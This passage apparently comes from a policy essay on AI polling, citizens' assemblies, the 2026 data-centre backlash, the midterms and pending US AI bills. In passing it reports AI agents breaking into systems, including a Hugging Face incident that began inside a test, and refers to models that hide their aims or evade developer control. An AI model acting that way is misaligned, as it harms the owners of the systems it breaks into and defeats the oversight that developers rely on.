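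Page and Shapiro would probably point out that support for a pause has changed little. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities told 2,444 Americans that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not, and 51% supported one. In September 2026, after three years of warnings and several break-ins by AI agents, Politico put support at 48%. The wordings differ, and Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer that a fifth of people chose. But the similar results suggest that about half the public has favored a pause throughout, and they give no sign that the summer's alarm created that support.

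### What a sponsor's wording can do

Organisations that pay for polls usually want a particular result, and they can often get it without saying anything false. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) is the source of the "8 to 1" claim for human control. The option that 80% of voters chose combined at least five promises, most of them hard to oppose: AI serves people and doesn't replace them, humans stay in charge, no one gains too much power, children and privacy are protected, and companies answer for harm. The option that 10% chose offered fast progress without heavy rules, safety mainly through engineering and testing, and markets deciding what works. It mentioned no benefit that an ordinary person would feel, such as new medicines or cheaper services.

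In the same survey, 69% agreed that governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and 9% disagreed. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 21% preferred a ban to mandatory standards. The bans differ in scope, since the first covers only superintelligence and the second covers anything more powerful than today's systems. But the Future of Life Institute also offered no alternative to the ban, and people find it easier to agree with a cautious-sounding statement than to choose it over another cautious policy.

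The industry's polls have the opposite slant. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, had Morning Consult poll 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 about preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from making their own AI rules. According to TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% preferred "a single national development policy" to "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" when given no "don't know" option.

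Before this question, the pollsters asked people how concerning it was that China could be winning the AI race, whether they agreed that a single national standard was important for American competitiveness, and whether they were worried that other countries were moving faster. After it, they asked a dozen more questions, nearly all presenting the case for one national standard, and then repeated the original question. The figure rose only four points, to 75%, which suggests that the framing of the choice had already produced most of the support.

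TechNet's summary also left out the word "national". It reports that 68% thought state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question was about "national security standards". It is not surprising that few people want state or local authorities to set those.

| Sponsor and date | What people were asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | One national AI policy, or 50 states with their own? | 71% national, 29% states | TechNet |
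| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Should Congress use a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI? | 57% oppose, 19% support | Institute for Family Studies |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | Should states be able to pass their own AI rules? | About two to one in favour | Tech Oversight Project |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | How much power should states keep? | About 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely, 16% none | AI Policy Institute |

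The conservative Institute for Family Studies concluded in *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* that the public firmly opposes preemption. Its question is slanted too, because people may dislike hiding an AI law in a military spending bill whatever the law says. Morning Consult carried out the third survey, reported in the Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026), less than a month after it carried out TechNet's, so a difference between polling firms can't explain why the two results point in opposite directions.

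If TechNet's and the Institute for Family Studies' samples both represent American voters, at least 28% of voters would give both majority answers (71% plus 57% minus 100%). The two answers are consistent, because a voter can want one national law and not want Congress to remove the states' laws before passing it. The AI Policy Institute's question included this view as an option, and it was the most popular answer. Anyone who read only one of the first two polls would misunderstand what these voters want.

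Sponsors can't, however, produce any result they like. The AI Policy Institute worded its question about federal oversight in eight ways. The wording affected support, which ranged from 59% to 78%, but a majority favoured oversight in every version. Organisations with less at stake get similar results. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

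A poll that both sides of a debate have worded together is better evidence than two polls that each side commissioned separately. In September 2024, the AI Policy Institute and an economist who opposed SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, agreed on questions for a poll of 1,018 likely voters in the state. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that supporters outnumbered opponents by two and a half to one.

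### What happens when people get time and evidence

If people wanted AI regulated out of ignorance, hearing the other side should change their minds. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has tested this with what it calls a policymaking simulation. Each person reads a briefing on a proposal and rates strong arguments for and against it before deciding (Program for Public Consultation, 2024). Experts from both sides check the text first.

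A total of 1,202 adults went through this process in the summer of 2025. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 79% favoured a compulsory government test for any AI that makes important decisions about people, for instance in health care or banking, and 78% favoured government audits of such systems. Support was as high among Republicans as among Democrats.

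Voice of the People, a non-profit that publishes the same kind of survey, reports that in a study of compulsory testing, majorities found four of the five arguments against it convincing but found the arguments in favour more convincing. Steven Kull, who directs the Maryland programme, described the public as "wary of government regulation" but warier of AI without it.

These surveys can't show how much the briefings changed anyone's mind, because people gave their recommendation only once, at the end. Only 7.9% of those approached took part, and they did so alone and online. But the results do show that a majority of participants favored testing even after hearing the objections.

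An earlier round, with 3,610 registered voters, dealt more directly with the gravest risks. After reading arguments from both sides, they favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. One would expect this from people who want development slowed but don't want their own country to slow down alone.

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public before and after a period of discussion. Between the two surveys, participants receive balanced material, debate in small groups and put questions to experts. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which developed the method, has applied it to AI several times. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) analyses one of these polls, a forum on chatbots held for Meta.

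In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. During discussion they became open to these uses too, provided there were safeguards, such as requiring an agent to ask before it completes an action. A yes-or-no poll would have missed this sensible refinement of their first answer.

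The forum's partners were companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. Academics and non-profits vetted the material, so it may well have been fair. But the people who choose the questions determine much of what a deliberation can conclude, and this one covered how AI agents should behave once they are on sale, not whether companies should build more powerful ones.

The lab's other recent exercise, in October 2025, concerned a Colorado law on AI that makes decisions about jobs, housing and health care. It involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not deliberate. Control groups show which changes would have happened anyway, for example because of the news. But with groups of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference in final answers only if the difference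 is at least about 9 points between the national groups, or about 18 between the Colorado groups.

### Forty people in Lausanne

The most thorough exercise of this kind took place in Switzerland. The University of Geneva and the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland for four days in November 2025. The participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five issues themselves, and wrote and voted on proposals without using AI.

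According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the assembly asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit how AI is used, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. It also wanted limits on AI's power to decide on its own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". The proposals show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy, but several are vague, and the tax would need a way to tell which provider caused which job losses.

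Participants in the Lausanne assembly viewed AI more favourably afterwards, and the change was statistically significant. Their main introduction came from a professor at the AI centre that organised the assembly. At Harvard, newcomers who listened to Nate Soares for an hour became more worried. Both groups may have learned true things and still have moved towards the speaker's view. Neither event had a comparison group.

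The Swiss participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But they also proposed lasting public funding for AI research, and the examples they gave included EPFL. An institution with no stake in the outcome would make a better host, even if the organisers did not steer the group.

Recruiting participants was harder. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 (2.5% of those invited) offered to give up four days. This fits Downs's argument that most people have little incentive to spend time learning about politics. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and included a smaller share of people on the right. The organisers partly corrected for this when they picked the final 40.

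A University of Edinburgh report, *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, recommends a permanent citizens' assembly for Britain. Even a well-run assembly would directly inform only its members, but the other 50 million or so voters could use its verdict as Lupia's voters used the insurers' position. Oregon has tried this with ballot measures. A panel of about two dozen randomly selected voters studied a measure for several days, and the state printed the panel's findings in the official pamphlet sent to every household. Voters who trust neither the companies nor the parties might trust people like themselves who had studied the issue.

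### Which questions need an expert?

Xiyue (2026), an advocate of citizens' assemblies, argues in the blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions behaved properly. Xiyue considers them badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge. Officials have to act in an emergency, Xiyue adds, but citizens can set limits in advance on what those officials may do.

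The Hugging Face break-in shows the difference between investigating an incident and judging policy. METR and Redwood Research needed 91 pages to reconstruct one week of the agents' behaviour, and no panel of volunteers could have done it. But a truck driver is as well placed as an engineer to say whether a company that needs a week to notice such an attack should be allowed to run its own tests without an inspector.

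Most policies contain questions of both kinds. A voter thinking about a pause is in effect asking whether

reduction in the risk × how bad the catastrophe would be > what the pause would cost

Experts should estimate the first term and much of the last, such as how long a pause would delay new medicines. Citizens should decide how bad a catastrophe would be compared with those delays, and who should bear the burden. Two people could agree that a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and still vote differently because one has a child with an incurable disease, and neither would be mistaken.

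Some questions about AI policy depend mostly on values, such as who should be liable for harm, whether chatbots may act as companions to children, and how to share the profits from AI. Others depend mostly on facts, such as whether a test can detect a model that hides its aims, or whether inspectors could catch a country that cheated on a treaty. Deciding whether federal law should override state AI laws involves a little of both, plus some knowledge of what the state laws require.

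Pollsters often ask how large people think the danger from AI is, but the case for a policy depends on how much it would reduce that danger. Someone can be certain that AI threatens humanity and still be right to oppose a pause, if she has good reason to think it would only let a less careful developer take the lead. It can also be right to support a pause while putting the danger at 1%, if the pause would remove most of that danger with few drawbacks. To judge a pause, voters need to hear from experts what it would change, which the familiar percentages for extinction don't show.

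## Has public concern changed votes and laws?

Anger about data centres has changed both votes and laws. Hundreds of American counties and towns have restricted or banned them, and in November 2026 local voters approved nearly every restriction on their ballots. Fear of an AI catastrophe has had much less effect. By early December it had led to a voluntary agreement at the White House and a number of bills in Congress, none of which had become law.

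### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

In The Argument's poll from early June 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. According to Jain, 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI. That leaves only about 2% who did both, so most of the voters who listed AI did not think extinction was likely. They were presumably concerned about AI's effects on jobs, children or electricity bills.

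The poll's headline unfairly describes the 25% as people who "don't care". A voter who can't pay her rent may name housing and health care as her top two issues and still be frightened of AI. We also don't know when these voters expected extinction to happen, and someone who expected it in the 2090s could reasonably put other issues first at the next election.

Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people feel it in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion. Polls showed for years that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but the issue hurt Republicans only after the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. The poll offers some support for his view, because voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis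 would make AI a priority, but a response would come too late if that crisis were extinction.

People may also rank the danger low because they see nothing they can do about it, as Witte's model of how people respond to frightening messages would predict. Voters can hardly choose a candidate based on AI policy if the candidates don't differ on it or if, like four in ten Americans, they trust neither party on the subject. These explanations are compatible with Jain's, and no one seems to have tested them against one another.

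In an NBC News exit poll for the 3 November midterm elections, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that about a quarter of voters in the AP Voter Poll called AI data centres crucial, far fewer than said the same of government corruption or the cost of living.

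The 6% and 56% figures aren't directly comparable, because the exit polls named the issue and let people call any number of issues crucial, while The Argument allowed only two. The exit polls were also about data centres, or about AI and data centres together, so they don't show how many people voted with extinction in mind. No poll since September seems to have repeated The Argument's question.

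### How opposition to data centres grew

Levy (2026) writes in *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* that few people had heard of a data centre two years before the midterms. Then five technology companies planned to spend more than $700 billion on data centres in the United States in 2026 alone, and developers went deep into the countryside looking for land. Conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups ended up on the same side, worried about water, pollution and the loss of farmland.

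Several pollsters recorded the change in opinion about data centers. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) compares two surveys taken a few months apart, and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) compares January with August. News Ghana's *Seven In Ten Americans Now Oppose Nearby Data Centers* and TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) report the longest series, from the energy news site Heatmap.

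| Pollster | What people said | Earlier result | Later result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | They would oppose a data centre nearby | 42%, September 2025 | 75%, August 2026 | News Ghana, TechRadar |
| Annenberg | They oppose new data centres in their area | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Pew | Data centres are mostly bad for the environment | 39%, January 2026 | 54%, August 2026 | Pew Research Center |
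| Pew | They are mostly bad for home energy costs | 38%, January 2026 | 50%, August 2026 | Pew Research Center |

The backlash against data centres is only loosely connected to fear of AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points while the share of people expecting AI to be bad for the country stayed at 39%. Frequent AI users were less pessimistic about AI in general than people who never used it, but opposed a nearby data centre about as often. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

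People also acted before they were well informed. In Pew's August survey, 12% of respondents had never heard of data centres, and between 18% and 32% were unsure about each of the five effects Pew asked about. But someone who knows that a building will go up next to her farm and use the same water has a fairly good idea of what is at stake for her.

Developers soon came under pressure. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary had won approval for a 40,000-acre data-centre campus beside the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The president of the state senate asked him to cut it by 75%. O'Leary refused, but within days he agreed to roughly halve it, telling NBC News, "I have no choice." TechRadar, citing Heatmap's research service, reported that more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centres by late summer. New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new ones.

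Texas went further than expected in August, when Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had called the state the "epicenter of AI development", announced that it would stop issuing permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that an automatic system was still issuing some permits, and the state shut it down. A count of announced restrictions therefore doesn't show how many were enforced or how many buildings they stopped.

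Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, tracked 47 local referendums on data centres held on election day in 12 states, 21 of them in Ohio. KSL reports that voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where officials had finished counting. (Other tallies, such as 40 out of 41, cover fewer places.) Towns that hold such a vote are probably the ones where opponents are best organised, so these results overstate support for restrictions in a typical town. Even so, in an AP poll, three-quarters of voters nationwide opposed a new data centre in their community.

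### What followed the September alarm

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence seems to predate the warnings from Anthropic's staff, though it is often taken for a response to them. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill to 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned. Sanders's office justified it by citing the summer's break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

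Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill to the press on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, and that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

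Six days later, on 29 September, Donald Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had decided to rename AI "super intelligence", so the title refers to AI in general. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised four layers of protection: controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from hacking into systems, so the summer's break-ins evidently influenced the text.

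The accord is one page long and nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord's four layers don't include publishing the auditors' findings, so a company could keep every promise without the public learning anything new. According to the text, however, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

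The main bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also predates the alarm. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with other members of both parties. It would make the largest developers publish how they manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements in these areas.

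On the same day, two days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents outside structured testing. The new power might therefore not have applied to the break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, and voters are unlikely to realize this from the name "kill switch".

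Anthropic had meanwhile been showing congressional offices its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes how it would work. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the most powerful models, and the companies could pay them. The evaluators would report an imminent danger within 72 hours, and the department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other part of the government could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

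Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The argument has some merit, because in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks without any such law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other leading companies had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

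Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because ideas such as Amodei's plan for slowing development were too new to put into legal language. He promised to rewrite the part on state laws. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and is unimpressed, because lawmakers learn from a company's opening offer what it would settle for. Without the leak, voters would have known about Anthropic's public calls for strong rules but not about the draft it was giving lawmakers.

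| Measure | What could stop a dangerous model | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence; federal approval for other advanced systems | Before Congress | Los Angeles Times |
| White House accord | The company's own controls, checked by an auditor | Signed, but not enforceable | Hindustan Times |
| FRONTIER Act | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Before Congress; Trahan is rewriting it | Crowell & Moring |
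| AI Kill Switch Act | An order from the Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee | Broadband Breakfast |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Not introduced; Anthropic promised changes | CNA |

Congress was already working on AI bills before the alarm. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 that had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. One of the few official steps with legal force was an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed that month to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

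### Why a county can act faster than Congress

Government delay helps opponents of data centres but hinders people who want AI regulated. A developer needs permission to build a data centre, so opponents win for the time being if a county board votes no or merely postpones its decision. An AI company generally doesn't need permission from Congress to train a more powerful model, so it can carry on while Congress delays.

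Passing a local moratorium also takes fewer people, either a handful of board members or a few thousand voters. A federal law has to get through the House, win 60 votes in the Senate and avoid the president's veto. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that this makes it much easier for a determined opponent to stop or weaken a bill than for supporters to pass one. In Downs's terms, someone who studies a local ballot measure also has a better chance of deciding the result and can expect to notice the difference.

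Voters can also oppose a local data centre without deciding whether AI is dangerous, and even someone who thinks AI will cure cancer can vote against one. A law on catastrophic risk, by contrast, requires agreement on what to test for, who should do the testing and what happens if China does nothing.

A town can also refuse a data centre with little effect on the rest of the country, because the developer can build elsewhere. This limits the effect of these moratoria on AI itself. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) cites Politico's view that the restrictions are unlikely to halt the spread of data centres but could make them more expensive, and that companies may move to states with fewer rules. If enough states refuse, a shortage of computing power could slow AI development more than any of the bills in Congress, even though nobody had voted for a slowdown as a safety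 policy.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, and took the governorships of Texas and Ohio. Many had campaigned against data centres. KSL reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one.

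In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) treat the election result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, thinks that calling it an AI election is "wish-casting" and that people were voting on Trump and the economy.

Kovacevich probably has the better explanation of who won. Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI hardly came up, and two prominent Republicans who moved towards public opinion lost anyway. Abbott had frozen permits in Texas, and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had introduced a bill to make data centres pay for the extra electricity and water they need. They may have changed position too late to convince anyone. But even Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs an AI safety group and thinks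 Abbott should have acted sooner, doubted that doing so would have won him the race.

Survey researchers reported in TPM that people who opposed data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people already angry with Trump may have turned against the data centres he kept praising. A better test would compare Democratic candidates who campaigned on data centres with similar candidates who did not, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

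The AI super PACs' overall win rates are also easy to misread, and individual races are more revealing. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by the industry-funded Leading the Future won their seats (85%), as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First, which wants more regulation (59%). But Leading the Future spread at least $54 million across more races, and many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it. Public First spent more than $63 million on fewer and often harder contests.

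UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* adds some of the sums.

| Candidate | AI super PAC money | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | $8 million against him from Leading the Future; $15 million for him from Public First | Lost his primary in June | NDTV Profit |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina | $4.8 million for her from Leading the Future's network and an allied committee | Lost a Senate race in a state Trump had won by 18 points | Miller and colleagues |
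| Scott Wiener, Democrat, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won a House seat | UA.News, NDTV Profit |
| Byron Donalds, Republican, Florida | Over $2 million for him from Leading the Future | Elected governor, after coming out for state AI rules that the group's funders oppose | NDTV Profit |

Bores lost even though his supporters in this fight spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, and Graham lost despite the industry's help. Neither side seems able to guarantee a win by spending more. Leading the Future's victory over Bores may have hurt the group, because it mobilised AI safety advocates. Greg Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested.

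Voters heard little about AI in many of these contests. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas Republican for "promoting American technology investment" without mentioning AI directly. Any votes it won him are not evidence that voters wanted less regulation. The winners with a record on AI regulation matter more. Wiener wrote California's AI safety law and Manny Rutinel helped to write Colorado's, and both will now sit in the House.

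### ControlAI and the British Parliament

In Britain, ControlAI tried to persuade politicians before AI had become an issue that decides votes. It asks the members of Parliament it briefs to sign a statement calling on the government to introduce binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed. The governing Labour Party had promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

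A hundred signatures is a good result for a small organisation, though it is well under a tenth of the two Houses. It shows that politicians will sign a warning about superintelligence when somebody explains it to them. But the British government controls most of Parliament's timetable, so signatures from ordinary members can't produce a law unless ministers want one.

In the European Union, by contrast, officials evidently didn't need a public outcry to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before most voters had an opinion on AI, and it became law three years later.

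### Public pressure, lobbying or events?

Public pressure was the main reason Abbott, Husted and O'Leary changed course on data centres. All three went against their own stated preferences, at a time when the president was urging everyone to build. It is hard to think of another explanation.

On catastrophic risk, events had more influence on the timing. The July bills came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Sanders cited the break-ins, and the White House accord contains a promise about hacking. But the break-ins can't be the whole explanation, because Obernolte and Trahan had developed the FRONTIER Act from a draft they published in June, before the news broke. The warnings from Anthropic's staff and the calls from Amodei and Altman to slow down came shortly before the accord and may have made it easier to arrange. Trump was dismissing such calls as the work of "negative forces", and the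 accord gave him something non-binding to sign.

Lobbying has most affected what the measures contain and which ones fail. In a February letter, the White House told Utah's senate leader that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, was "unfixable". The bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a committee with no votes against, but it died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Probably few Utahns knew about the letter. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so writing the bill did him no obvious harm.

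The midterms may have shifted the balance a little towards voters. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. He works for a progressive advocacy group, which gives him a reason to say so, but the new bills are moving in the direction he predicts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require companies to disclose when AI systems help to build their successors.

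### Are the parties moving apart?

In late 2025 almost the same share of Republicans and Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By September 2026 the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too fast, but this was a different question, so the two results are not directly comparable. The parties' leaders had moved apart by then, with Trump defending data centres and many Democrats campaigning against the industry.

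Public concern about a danger that people can see, such as a data centre, seems fairly resistant to party loyalty. Republican voters should have become friendlier to data centres if they were simply following Trump, but between January and August the share who told Pew Research Center that the buildings were mostly bad for the environment rose from 31% to 47%. Among Democrats it rose from 50% to 62%, so the gap between the parties shrank from 19 points to 15. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their area.

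Public opinion on catastrophic risk may be less resistant to partisan influence, because most people hear of the risk only second-hand. Trump's side has gained little from the subject so far. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". But Democrats can now bring AI bills to a vote, and once they do, voters will hear AI safety discussed as a partisan dispute far more often than they did in 2025.

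The agreement matters because Democrats can't pass a law alone. With 56 senators, they need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. To override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November, but a bill backed by only one party would struggle to pass.

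Some Republicans are still willing to work with them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas is one of its three chairs. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has joined a Democrat in proposing to make companies liable when their AI agents hack someone. After the election he became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centres.
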